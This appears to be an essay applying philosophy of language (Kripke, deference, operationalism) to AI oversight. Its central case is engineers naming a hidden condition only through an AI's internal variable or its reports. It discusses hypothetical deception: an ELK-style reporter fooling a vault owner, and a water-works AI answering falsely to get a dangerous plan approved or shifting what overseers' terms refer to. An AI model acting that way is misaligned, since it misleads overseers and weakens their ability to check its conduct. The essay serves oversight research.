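# When overseers can refer to a fact only through the AI system they oversee

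## What does it mean to pick out a fact through the AI system being overseen?

AI oversight is the work of checking what an AI system does and deciding what it may do. Much of this work consists of asking the system questions, such as whether a plan is safe or a log is accurate, and acting on the answers. The overseer is the person or group that asks the questions and uses the answers to judge the system's conduct. Philosophers of language call the thing, property or fact that a word or question is about its *referent*, and they use *reference fixing* for whatever settles which referent a word has. The AI system usually plays no part in reference fixing. "Is pump 4 running?" is about a pump in a building, and it would be about the same pump if the system gave a false answer or if nobody had ever built the system.

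Modern AI systems acquire their inner workings through training, so nobody chooses in advance which features of the world they register, and their overseers may have no concept for some of those features. An overseer can still ask about such a feature by referring to it indirectly, as "whatever this internal variable tracks" or "whatever these answers track". (An internal variable is a measurable quantity inside the system, such as a direction in its activations, which are the numbers it computes while it processes an input.) But what these phrases refer to depends on the same system whose honesty and accuracy are in doubt. If the system changes, they might refer to something else, and the overseer would then get a true answer to a question nobody meant to ask.

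Philosophers studied roundabout reference of this kind long before AI, and their stock example is a planet.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its predicted path. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke uses the case to show how someone can name a thing known only by its effects. If Le Verrier had decided, before anyone had seen the planet, to call whichever planet was causing the discrepancies "Neptune", the word would have referred to that planet from then on, even though he could not point to it. Everything he went on to say with the word would have been true or false of that planet. The occasion on which someone introduces a word and gives it its referent is called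 a *dubbing*.

Kripke was right to put an "if" in his story of Neptune being named before it was sighted. According to Kollerstrom's *The Naming of Neptune* (2009), Johann Galle spotted the planet from Berlin just after midnight on the night of 23–24 September 1846. His letter reached Le Verrier on the 28th, and Le Verrier proposed the name "Neptune" in an account that two French newspapers printed on the 30th. The Linda Hall Library uses the same chronology in discussing an old star chart that has "Neptune" written beside the new planet's position. Nobody could have written that on the night of the discovery, because the planet did not yet have the name. The dubbing before the sighting is therefore a supposition, but Kripke's point still holds because he needs only that such a dubbing could have succeeded.

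Le Verrier found the right planet with a partly wrong theory of it. The American astronomer Benjamin Gould, whom Kollerstrom quotes, wrote in 1850 that the new planet's orbit was "totally irreconcilable" with the computations that had led to its detection. If Le Verrier had picked it out as "the planet that follows the orbit I have computed", no planet would have fitted. "The planet that causes these discrepancies" is a less demanding description, and a planet did fit it. Kripke makes a similar remark about "Phosphorus", which people introduced as a name for the morning star although Venus is not a star. He suggests that in such cases a more cautious description, if the speaker has one, is what really fixes the referent.

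Caution does not always help. Mercury's orbit also showed an unexplained irregularity, and in 1859 Le Verrier attributed it to another unseen body, a planet or a group of asteroids inside Mercury's orbit. That year an amateur astronomer reported an object crossing the face of the Sun, and Le Verrier announced the discovery of a planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without an extra planet. Le Verrier had used the method that found Neptune, inferring a cause from a real discrepancy and naming it, but this time the name had no referent. Kripke holds that no merely possible person would have been Sherlock Holmes, had that person existed, and *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong* reports that he says the same of Vulcan.

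On Kripke's picture, as *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong* describes it, a baptism fixes what a name refers to, either by a description or by pointing, but no description becomes the name's meaning. If the baptism picks out nothing, the name has no referent to keep when we talk about how things might have been. Le Verrier could not tell from his calculations alone which of his two planets, Neptune and Vulcan, was real.

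### Fixing a referent and giving a meaning

Kripke uses the metre bar to distinguish two ways a description can be used in a dubbing. Someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick S in Paris. Because the stick's length can change, he specifies its length at a fixed time t₀. Does "one metre" now *mean* "the length of S at t₀"?

Stick S might have been longer than a metre at t₀, because heat would have stretched it. Nobody could coherently say this if "one metre" meant "the length of S at t₀". Kripke concludes that the stipulation fixes the referent of "one metre" without giving its meaning. The speaker picks out a certain length by an accidental fact about it, that a stick in Paris has it. From then on his phrase stands for that length, even when he talks about situations in which the stick has a different one.

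Kripke calls an expression that behaves like this a *rigid designator*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* opens by defining it as an expression that stands for the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never stands for anything else. (A possible world is a complete way things could have been.) "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as seen in the evening, is rigid, but "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" is not, because that phrase might have designated Mars if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus.

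A description can also designate different things at different times. On an evening when a passing comet outshines Venus, "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" designates the comet, while "Hesperus" still designates Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes rigidity across possibilities from rigidity across times, and notes that a term can have one without the other. "The length of S at t₀" is not rigid across possibilities, since S could have had another length at t₀. Yet once t₀ has passed, nothing anyone does to the stick can change which length the phrase designates. A *dated description* is one tied like this to how things stood at the dubbing. For an overseer who wonders whether next month's retraining will change what her terms designate, the date matters more than rigidity in Kripke's original sense.

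Kripke does not think that most names work through descriptions. Someone who knows only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" can still refer to Feynman, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that leads back to the man. Descriptions matter more at an initial baptism, when something is first named. An overseer is in this position when she coins a word for something no earlier speaker has named, so she has no chain to rely on. Her description must also pick out the thing without using the new word. In Kripke's example, deciding that "Glunk" shall refer to the man one calls "Glunk" does not determine whom the name refers to.

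### Two kinds of deference

People may rely on experts for what to believe or for what their own words refer to. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch give a rough formula for each. In *epistemic deference*, a person gives high credence to what the experts tell her about some topic T. In *semantic deference*, she wants her word "T" to refer to whatever the experts use it to refer to.

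*From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement* (De Brabanter and Leclercq, 2023) illustrates the difference between epistemic and semantic deference with a classroom case. A student learns the word "synecdoche" (the figure of speech in which a part stands for a whole, as when "hands" means sailors). She defers epistemically to her teacher, because she believes what the teacher tells her about synecdoche. She defers semantically to the best experts in rhetoric, as the teacher does, because their definition determines what the word means when she uses it. If the teacher gives a bad example, the student acquires a false belief about synecdoche, but her word keeps its meaning. If the experts had settled on another definition, she would have been talking about something else.

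Philosophers dispute how much semantic deference occurs in ordinary language. Many credit Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge with the view that laypeople's words refer through deference to experts. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that neither philosopher said this and that the view is false. For example, a person who takes religious gurus to be the authorities on arthritis defers to the wrong people, but his word "arthritis" still refers to arthritis. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination*, also seek an explanation without deferential criteria, but they say it is widely accepted that facts about a speaker's community can affect what her words refer to.

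An overseer who coins a word doesn't need to settle most of this argument. It concerns what speakers need in order to share a word already in use, whereas she can make her deference explicit. Kripke allows that someone could decide to use "Socrates" for whoever the Greeks called by that name, which is semantic deference by stipulation. Two points from the dispute still apply to her case.

Burge describes a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history, in a community where doctors apply "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments. There the patient's word refers to something else, but he notices no difference. Similarly, if an overseer lets what her word refers to depend on facts outside her head, those facts can differ without her noticing.

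The other is Cappelen and Deutsch's observation that someone can be an expert on a topic without being competent with a particular word for it. A leading arthritis specialist who speaks only Mandarin knows the disease thoroughly but doesn't know how to use the English word "arthritis". Similarly, an AI system could contain a variable that tracks some condition very accurately, while the system's sentences about that condition track the variable poorly or not at all.

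### The water works

Suppose an AI system runs a town's water-treatment works. Every morning it draws up a plan for the day's chemical doses, filter cleaning and pump switching, which the engineers approve or reject. Some plans fail, meaning that the water leaving the works falls below standard a day or two later. An engineer going through recordings of the system's activations finds an internal variable, v, that rises while the system draws up certain plans, many of which later fail. Other plans fail when v is low, for reasons everyone at the works understands, such as a burst main.

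The engineers compare v with everything they measure: turbidity, chlorine, flow, temperature and pump wear. Nothing matches, alone or in any combination they try. They have no concept for what v registers, but they still want to keep it out of their water, so they coin the word "K" for whatever v tracks. "Tracks" here stands for the relation, whatever it turns out to be, that makes a variable or an answer about one fact and no other. Correlation, causation and biological-style function are all candidates, and they do not always give the same result.

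Processing the recordings takes a day, which is too long for a plan due to start at noon. So the engineers ask the system, "Does this plan involve K?", and rely on its *report*, meaning what it outputs when asked. The works now has two routes to K, one through v and one through the report.

The engineers' position resembles Le Verrier's in 1846. They know an effect and can describe its cause only as the cause of that effect. They also run the risk he ran in 1859, that the supposed cause doesn't exist. The failures and the rise in v are real, but v may respond to a jumble of unrelated conditions, or to a quirk of the training data that corresponds to nothing in the pipes. In either case "K" might have no referent, and then no plan involves K, however high v climbs. The engineers' wording does avoid one further risk. If they had defined K as "the pump fault that v tracks", "K" might have failed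 to refer simply because what v tracks has nothing to do with pumps.

Kripke points out that someone who uses stick S to fix the length of the metre knows, without measuring anything, that S is one metre long at t₀. In the same way, the engineers know as soon as they name K that v tracks it, if K exists. This knowledge follows from their stipulation, so it is not a check on the variable, and they cannot learn from it what K is or whether K harms the water.

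The comparison with Neptune breaks down because the intermediaries differ. The engineers refer to K through the system they are supposed to be overseeing, which answers their questions and changes with every update. Le Verrier referred to Neptune through Uranus, which no one could question or retrain, and whose later movements could not have made "Neptune" the name of a different planet.

### Four readings of "K"

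"K is whatever v tracks" leaves two things open. First, "K" could refer to whatever v tracks at any given time, or it could keep referring to what v tracked on the day of the dubbing. Second, once the engineers have spent months relying on the system's answers, it may no longer be clear that v still determines what their word refers to. Perhaps "K" now means whatever the system's reports of K track. (This need not repeat the "Glunk" mistake, provided that what the reports track is picked out by some relation between the reports and the world that does not itself depend on what "K" refers to.) Together, the two open points give four readings.

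| | What it tracks now | What it tracked at the dubbing |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the variable** | *Current-variable reading*: K is whatever v tracks at the time of the question | *Dated-variable reading*: K is whatever v tracked on the day the engineers coined the word |
| **Through the report** | *Current-report reading*: K is whatever the system's reports of K track at the time of the question | *Dated-report reading*: K is whatever those reports tracked when the engineers tied the word to them |

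Suppose an update in June changes what v tracks. Before the update, v tracked a condition in the works that we can call C, although the engineers have no such label. Afterward, it tracks another condition, D. In July, an engineer asks whether a plan involves K. She is asking about D on the current-variable reading and about C on the dated-variable reading. Her words and thoughts are the same in both cases, and she may not know that the update affected v. A *reference shift* is a change in what a word refers to while the word and its users' intentions seem to stay the same.

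Rigid designation does not rule out such a shift. The word "now" picks out a different moment each time someone says it, but philosophers generally count it as rigid because on each occasion it stands for that moment even in talk of how things might have gone. On a current reading, "K" could work the same way. Each time an engineer used it, it would refer to the same thing across possibilities, but what it referred to could differ from one month to the next. To keep the same subject through June, the engineers need to include a date in the description or make the word rigid over time in some other way.

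The correct reading depends on what the engineers did and intended when they introduced the word, and they may not have considered which reading they meant. On Kripke's model, a dubbing happens once, which favours the dated readings. But people who say "whatever v tracks" while watching a live display of v may well intend the phrase as shorthand that applies afresh each time they look.

The choice determines how much power the system has over the conversation. Ball remarks in *Metasemantic Ethics* that if experts can determine what other people's words mean, they can use that power responsibly or irresponsibly. Here the system being overseen would have that power, and it could use it unintentionally, since a routine update could change what the overseers' words mean just as a deliberate manoeuvre could.

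The worry is that the system could *change the subject*, meaning that some change in it after the dubbing would alter what "K" refers to while the engineers go on using the word as before. On the current-report reading, a change in the pattern of its answers can do this, so that a "no" that would have been false of the old K is true of the new one. On the current-variable reading, a change in what v tracks can do it, but a change in the answers alone cannot. If v stays the same and the system says "no" to a plan that involves K, the "no" is false. On the two dated readings, the state of the system on the day of the dubbing helps determine what K is, and no later change in v or in the reports can change what "K" refers to. The system can still give false answers about K later, perhaps ones that the engineers have no way to catch.

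## Does an overseer ever lack every other way to refer?

The engineers at the water works describe K only as whatever v tracks, and one might doubt that anyone ever lacks another way to describe a fact. People learn their words from other people, and an engineer who is worried about the water can ask about it directly. Research on getting AI systems to disclose what they know mostly starts from ordinary questions like this, and its best-known example concerns a diamond.

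### The diamond in the SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera, but the building has far too many sensors and actuators for her to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would approve of. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera is shown a false picture, and their predicted video looks just as good.

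To predict that false picture, the predictor must take account of the tampering. It therefore has *latent knowledge*, information it uses but does not include in its output. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, the *reporter*, which draws on the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can see for themselves what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they cannot follow.

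This training could produce two very different reporters. Suppose the predictor and the owner each model the world with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The owner has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor instead has a variable for every point in space, giving what is at that point. A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the points and sets the owner's variable to match. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. The two give identical answers in training as long as the people who label the training cases make no mistakes, but their answers differ when somebody fools the camera.

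The owner's question is about the diamond whichever reporter she gets, and no answer can change that. If a human simulator answers "yes" when the pedestal is empty, the answer is false and may leave her with false beliefs.

Direct translation would not help the engineers, however. Christiano and colleagues expect each variable in the person's network to correspond to some function of the predictor's variables, but they do not need the reverse, so the predictor may have variables that contribute to nothing in the person's network. Their example is set in Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell, while the imagined people see only how many cells are alive in each large block. From these counts they infer a few kinds of object, and they put whatever confuses them into the catch-all categories "active" and "stable".

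Suppose, extending the example, that one recurring pattern of cells does something harmful and that people have always called it "active". A perfect direct translator would output "active" each time the pattern appeared, which would be correct but wouldn't distinguish the harmful pattern from other patterns called "active". Condition C, which v tracked before the June update, is like this pattern because the engineers' model has no variable for it that a translator could set.

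### Questions that already have a subject

Christiano and colleagues list features that would together make a convincing case of failure, in which the system knew a better answer than it gave, though they do not formally define what a system knows. The question must be "unambiguously about something 'out there' in the real world", which they call Z. Z must have observable effects that the person approximately understands. The system must understand how the person uses the relevant language. Some feature of the system's computation must also correlate robustly with Z, in a way that helps the system do well at its task.

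The engineers have something like that last feature, since v is a feature of the system's computation. But the owner of the vault starts with the diamond, so if a feature stops correlating with the diamond's presence, she can conclude that the feature has become a bad guide to it. The engineers start with v and hope that there is a Z. If v stops correlating with C, an engineer who uses "K" on the current-variable reading cannot say that v has become a bad guide to K, because K is by definition whatever v now tracks.

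Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that are already meaningful to the person and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. They set aside ambiguous definitions and the explanation of novel concepts. They look for cases where a proposed training strategy clearly fails, and arguments over what a question means would make those cases harder to identify.

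The restriction excludes a good deal, as one example shows. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he picks 7, influenced by tiny machines in his brain. If Alice then asks an AI system why Bob picked 7, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as an answer, because she never had any further explanation in mind. But suppose she asks Bob for the capital of France, and he answers "Paris" only because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts. Alice does have a model of how people know capitals, and "he learned it in school" would be plainly wrong as an explanation.

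Before anyone at the works noticed v, the engineers attributed their unexplained failures to bad luck. By the standard of the Alice example, a system could keep attributing them to bad luck even though v had risen during every failed plan. Christiano and colleagues explicitly say they can tolerate important events beyond human understanding "where the human has no way to ask about them at all".

The engineers, though, can point to v and ask about whatever it tracks. They have no concept of C, so their question isn't meaningful in the way narrow elicitation requires, but they can still ask it. This middle case arises whenever people find a variable inside a system before they understand what it tracks. A definition of elicitation that covers only concepts people already have, and treats everything else as out of reach, leaves this case out.

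That may not matter in practice. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves, and nobody needs an unfamiliar concept to see whether a person is alive and well. The engineers could likewise forget about K and ask, "Will the water that leaves the works on Thursday fall below standard?" They understand that question, and no update to the system can change what it is about. If they could count on an honest and accurate answer, they would need K much less.

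An overseer should use this option when she can, but it is available only if she can already describe the harm she fears and the system can foresee it. Christiano and colleagues discuss harms that do not meet the first condition. In one of their cases, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and devotes himself to making them. He can look back over those years and find nothing wrong, and narrow elicitation would not flag the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest addressing this by consulting the people he might have become if he had seen other advertisements, since nearly all of them would consider the paperclips a bad outcome.

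They also say that people might need new concepts to judge whether an alien form of life has moral value, and they leave that judgement to later and wiser people. This is sensible if there is nothing to ask about yet. But if an overseer had found a variable that rose whenever a system chose advertisements like the marketer's, she would have a reason to ask about it today, in whatever words she could manage.

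### A name for every variable

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and prove that training on feedback about behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system. They use *causal influence diagrams*, graphs whose nodes stand for decisions, rewards and facts about the environment, and whose arrows mostly stand for causal influence. In their running example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not sunshine. Sunshine is therefore *latent*, meaning that it affects the measurements but nobody observes it directly.

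In this framework a question is simply the name of a variable, and an answer is one of its possible values. Friedl and colleagues assume that each variable has a unique name. They can then define honesty. Write o for what the system observes and $\Pr_A$ for the probabilities in the system's own model of the world. An answer y to a question about variable Y is honest if, for every possible value ŷ,

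$$\Pr_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o).$$

In words, the system gives the value of Y that it considers most likely. The definition applies once someone has said which variable Y is. The engineers' question counts only if K has a node in both the environment and the system's model, and the engineers' word already names K. Friedl and colleagues assume that these conditions hold. They give the environment and the system's model the same variables, which rules out any *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the categories that the system and the overseer use to model the world. They also assume that questions refer unambiguously in a language that developers and the system share.

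They list both assumptions as limitations, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world. That question arises when people have a concept that the system lacks. The engineers have the opposite problem, because the system contains a variable they have no concept for.

Using the word "latent" for both situations makes them look more alike than they are. The developers in the weather example cannot measure sunshine, but they know what it is. Another example from Friedl and colleagues is closer to the water works. A drone streams raw laser measurements to a person, and the system can use them to judge the shapes of nearby objects. The person cannot interpret the measurements but still knows what a shape is and can ask about it.

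Friedl and colleagues describe Neptune as a latent variable in the astronomers' model, which became observable to Galle when he used the telescope. In the diagram, his telescope adds an arrow from a node that is already there. Le Verrier had to decide earlier whether to include a node at all, and the reasoning that led him to add one for Neptune later led him to add one for Vulcan. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system's model contains exactly the variables that the environment contains, so it cannot contain a Vulcan, and "K" cannot turn out to name nothing. This is a reasonable simplification for a theorem about training, but whether "K" names anything is what the engineers most need to find out.

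### Concepts that began inside a system

Chess offers a real case of people learning a concept from a machine. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may have picked up ideas that human players never had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations and found candidates by contrasting the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They kept a candidate only if another version of the network could learn it from examples and it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

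They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four leading grandmasters. Each grandmaster first attempted a set of positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, then studied positions together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally attempted new positions. All four did better on the final positions than on the first.

When Schut and colleagues first isolated one of these directions, they were in much the same situation as the engineers. They could describe the concept as whatever that direction represented, and they could collect chess positions where it was strongly present. The grandmasters also received no definition, only positions and moves, but they seem to have learned something they could use without the network. If so, an overseer's dependence on the system may be temporary.

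Only four players took part, and because AlphaZero supplied the solutions, a better score might partly reflect a general feel for its style of play. Chess is also an unusually favourable setting, because players can all see the whole board, discuss the same position, and play on to find out whether a move was good. Nobody can show C to the engineers for them to examine in this way.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), John Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model by training only each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The training examples paired each new word with answers that had a chosen trait, such as flattery, a certain length or being wrong. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant.

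A fluent definition can be false, so the researchers replaced the word in a prompt with its definition and checked whether the model's answers still showed the trait. Some definitions passed. They also found what they call machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that look unrelated to the trait to a human reader but have a similar effect on the model.

For traits like flattery, the researchers had plenty of other ways to refer. They chose the trait and could recognise it in an answer, so they could catch a bad definition. The machine-only synonyms cast doubt on the assumption of a shared language, because a word with a familiar public meaning does something else inside the model. If the engineers trained a new word on plans selected by v, they could still ask for a definition and substitute it for the word. If the substitution worked, they would know that the word and the definition affect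 the model in the same way, but not yet what in the pipes either one refers to.

### Do the engineers have another description?

The claim that an overseer has no other way to refer to a fact is nearly always false if taken literally. The engineers can speak of "the cause of the failures on the 3rd and the 9th of March", which is ordinary English. The phrase "whatever v tracks" is also ordinary English, except for the variable's label.

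A second description helps only if it refers to the same thing as the first. A burst main, rather than C, may have caused the failure on the 9th. Some plans with a high v did not fail, so C may be present without doing damage, or it may do damage only in warm weather. "The cause of these failures" might therefore refer to something broader or narrower than C, or to something next to C in the same chain of causes. The engineers have many descriptions, but no good reason yet to believe that any of the others refers to the same thing as "whatever v tracks".

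They are better off than some overseers, since they know of at least one likely effect of C. Suppose a variable helps a system predict its inputs but isn't correlated with any failure or measurement that anyone can identify. An overseer could still list the occasions when the variable was high. But she would have picked those occasions by checking the variable, so the list would only record its past values and wouldn't give her another way to refer to what the variable represents. She would be about as close as anyone can get to referring to something only through the system.

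Another objection appeals to the public history of words. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. Perhaps the engineers likewise need no description of their own, because the language they share with others determines what their words refer to. Whether this helps depends on how a community establishes what its words refer to, and on how much of a community uses a word that is only a day old.

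### What a community can do for a new word

Putnam, as quoted by Cappelen and Deutsch, says the ways of recognising gold are present in the community "considered as a collective body". Most people can use the word "gold" without being able to test for gold, because others can. At the water works, nobody can test for K. If the ability to recognise K has to exist somewhere, only the system could have it, and treating the system as the community's expert would give it the authority that the engineers are worried about.

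They need not accept this. Cappelen and Deutsch think Putnam's claim about recognition is implausible, since people could use the word "COVID" before they knew how to recognise every case of the disease. A word can refer to something even when every available test for that thing is poor. So the system may be the best detector of K without helping to determine what "K" means.

In Burge's arthritis case, the community has settled conventions for using the word "arthritis", and these hold even when one patient gets it wrong. By its second day, "K" could have the beginnings of such a convention. A new colleague who thinks K is a type of pump fault would still be talking about K and would be saying something false about it, so the engineers could correct her. But if the engineers themselves botched the dubbing, they have no older convention to correct it by.

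De Brabanter and Leclercq take their case of the student and the word "synecdoche" from François Recanati. They trace the meaning of the student's word to the experts in rhetoric, but report that Recanati traces it to the teacher's own vocabulary. Recanati represents this deference formally with a *deferential operator*, which takes a word and the person to whom the speaker defers, and yields whatever the word expresses for that person.

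This kind of deference works if the other party already means something by the word. Suppose an engineer defers to the system in this way when she says "K", a word that was new to the system when the engineers typed it in. If the system uses "K" to mean whatever the engineers mean by it, each side defers to the other and neither gives the word a meaning. If training has given the system some more definite use of "K", what she means by the word depends on that use.

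De Brabanter and Leclercq describe another kind of deference that suits the engineers better. They argue that speakers let the nature of certain samples determine the meaning of a word like "water", and defer to present experts only because those experts currently know most about the samples. Ultimately, speakers defer to whichever future experts would have the final word, as stand-ins for the world itself.

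The engineers could introduce "K" in this way, using the recorded plans as their samples. If a chemist identified C ten years later, it would turn out that the engineers had been talking about C all along, and that the system had been one more fallible source of information about it. But v determined which plans became the samples. The chemist might find that the plans have nothing in common, or that they share several conditions and nothing the engineers did makes "K" refer to one rather than another.

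Cappelen and Deutsch would drop deference from the theory of reference entirely. They point out that people talk about tallness without difficulty, though nobody is an expert on it. One of them was once on a flight with all the world's experts on quotation, and if it had crashed, everyone else could still have used the word "quotation". They also imagine Alfred, an anarchist whose neighbour tells him about a new baby, Alpha. Alfred has read Kripke and refuses to form the intention to use the name for whomever his neighbour uses it for, yet when he complains about Alpha's screaming, he is still talking about the baby. On their view, a web of causal and historical connections joins speakers who share a word, and they do not expect anyone to find neat necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

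An engineer on the night shift who picks up "K" from the log is like Alfred. She can refer to K without trusting the system's answers or deferring to it at all. But the argument is about people who receive a word from others, and the requirement that Cappelen and Deutsch attack exempts speakers who are introducing a term. The night engineer's word refers to K because she got it from the day engineers, and theirs refers to K, if it does, because of v. The word's public history leads back to a dubbing that was made through the system only yesterday.

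They also argue that wanting a word to mean something is not enough to make it do so, which gives the engineers some protection after the dubbing. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, Max cannot make his own "dog" mean cat by deciding to mean what Bob means, even if Bob knows more about cats and dogs. Likewise, once "K" has an established use at the works, a tired engineer who decides to mean by it whatever the system means does not change what the word means. The first day is unusually important because "K" had no established use at the dubbing to prevent such a change.

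Schroeter and Schroeter give a more detailed account of what speakers share, called the *binding model*. On this model, two uses of a word express the same concept if the right causal and historical links join them into one continuing tradition, whose members take themselves to be thinking about the same thing. Reference belongs by default to the tradition as a whole, and it may depend on the members' beliefs, on what in the environment prompts them to use the word, and on the interests the word serves. Schroeter and Schroeter prefer this model to a theory on which every speaker has her own criterion for what a word refers to, such as "whatever the tree experts count as an elm", and two people share a concept if their criteria match. They object that this theory splits concepts much too finely. Two people may trust the same botanists and still have different criteria, because they would trust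 different people in some imaginary society.

On the day after the dubbing, the tradition behind "K" consists of a few conversations and a page of notes, so an interpreter would have little evidence apart from v. But she could consider why the engineers introduced the word: they were concerned about the water and had certain failed plans in mind. If v responded strongly to a contaminant and faintly to the time of day, this would be a reason to take K to be the contaminant. As the engineers run tests and argue about the results, the tradition grows and v becomes a smaller part of it.

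The system can become a larger part of the tradition of using "K" in the same period. If its answers about K count as uses of the word, they belong to the tradition and help determine what it is about. Schroeter and Schroeter write about thinkers, and one could deny that a program that runs a water works is a thinker. Even then, its answers would prompt the engineers' own uses. An engineer who writes "K again today" in the log because the system answered "yes" adds to the tradition. The system's answers will soon prompt most log entries, since the recordings take a day to process and plans start at noon.

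## Can a report be wrong about a subject that the report itself defines?

Once the system's answers prompt most of the log entries about K, the engineers could easily fall into a simple rule: a plan involves K if the system says "yes" when asked, and otherwise it doesn't. Nobody has to decide on this rule. It is enough that people stop using the word in any other way. The rule is the current-report reading in its strictest form, and it leads to an odd conclusion:

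1. "K" refers to whatever the system's reports track.
2. The reports track a condition if the system says "yes" to every plan that has it and "no" to every plan that lacks it.
3. So a plan involves K exactly when the system says "yes" to it.
4. A "yes" would be false only if the plan did not involve K, and a "no" only if it did. Step 3 rules out both.
5. So every report about K is true, whatever the system says.

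A question tests a system only if the system could answer it wrongly. Suppose the system says "no" to Tuesday's plan, and on Thursday the water fails just as it did in March. The engineers cannot conclude that the system missed K, because under step 3 its "no" means that the plan did not involve K, so something else must have spoiled the water. Even if the system said "no" to get a dangerous plan approved, its answer about K would be true.

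The answers could still be useful. If nine in ten plans that get a "yes" go on to fail, the engineers should reject such plans. But they would learn this by counting failures, and they would be using "yes" to predict failure, without needing to ask whether it was true.

The strict rule also fails if the system is asked twice whether the same plan involves K and answers "yes" at eight o'clock and "no" at nine. Either the plan stopped involving K, although nobody altered it, or it both does and doesn't involve K. People who define a subject by a procedure therefore tend to loosen the definition, as happened in psychology.

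### Defining a thing by its test

The American physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ways of measuring pressure that nobody could check against the old ones. In 1927 he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) doubts that he intended a universal theory of meaning, but others made one out of his remarks. According to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, psychologists embraced the idea far more enthusiastically than the physicists for whom he wrote.

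The psychologist Edwin Boring had already said something similar in 1923. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

Boring soon loosens the definition. He describes intelligence as the *capacity* to do well in a test, and a person can have a capacity without showing it on a given day. He also says that every test measures some special ability, such as arithmetic, in addition to intelligence, which is the "common factor" behind the scores. By the end he says that the tests measure intelligence "roughly although not very finely". A score cannot be a rough measure of itself, so he cannot mean that intelligence is simply the score.

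The engineers could loosen their rule in the same way and say that a plan involves K if the system would usually say "yes" to it. A single "no" might then be false, perhaps because of a hardware fault. But if the system consistently said "no" to a certain kind of plan, those answers would still be true by definition, and consistent falsehoods are more dangerous to an overseer than occasional ones.

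The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the standard objection to the extreme form of operationalism. If a concept means nothing beyond the method used to measure it, the method is automatically valid, and asking whether it works is pointless. The question becomes interesting only when the concept has some further meaning that the method can fit or fail to fit.

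The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. We can ask whether this is a good measure because we know other things about hunger, such as that a sick rat may refuse to eat even after a day without food. The engineers know hardly anything about K that they could use to make a similar check. Their word is based on the variable v, the reports, a few failed plans and a worry about the water. If they let the reports define it, they discard the rest.

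Bridgman would have objected to the engineers' habits for a different reason. He held that two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, which should have separate names. He let scientists use one name when the results agreed, but only for convenience. The engineers identify K both by v and by the report, so by his standard they should have two terms, such as "K-by-variable" and "K-by-report". If v is high while the system says "no", neither is wrong, because they concern different things.

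Carl Hempel complained that this caution would multiply concepts without end. He also thought that scientists need to be free to revise the procedure they first used to define a concept as they learn more. The historian and philosopher of science Uljana Feest suggests that the better operationists in psychology allowed for this. On her account, they used an operational definition to specify, partially and provisionally, which signs they took to indicate what they were studying. An engineer who treats a "yes" as a provisional sign of K can later decide that it was a bad sign, but only if "K" refers to something besides the "yes".

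### Reflecting a fact and determining it

A perfect match between reports and K is not enough to show that the reports define K, because a flawless detector's reports would also match. The difference is whether the reports explain K or K explains the reports, and the British philosopher Crispin Wright devised a way to tell.

Whether a joke is humorous plausibly depends on whether people would laugh at it. Whether an object is pear-shaped doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of course notes, sets out his test for sorting such cases. Take a simple statement p that uses the concept, and try to complete the equation

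$$p \iff \forall S\,(C \to S \text{ believes that } p),$$

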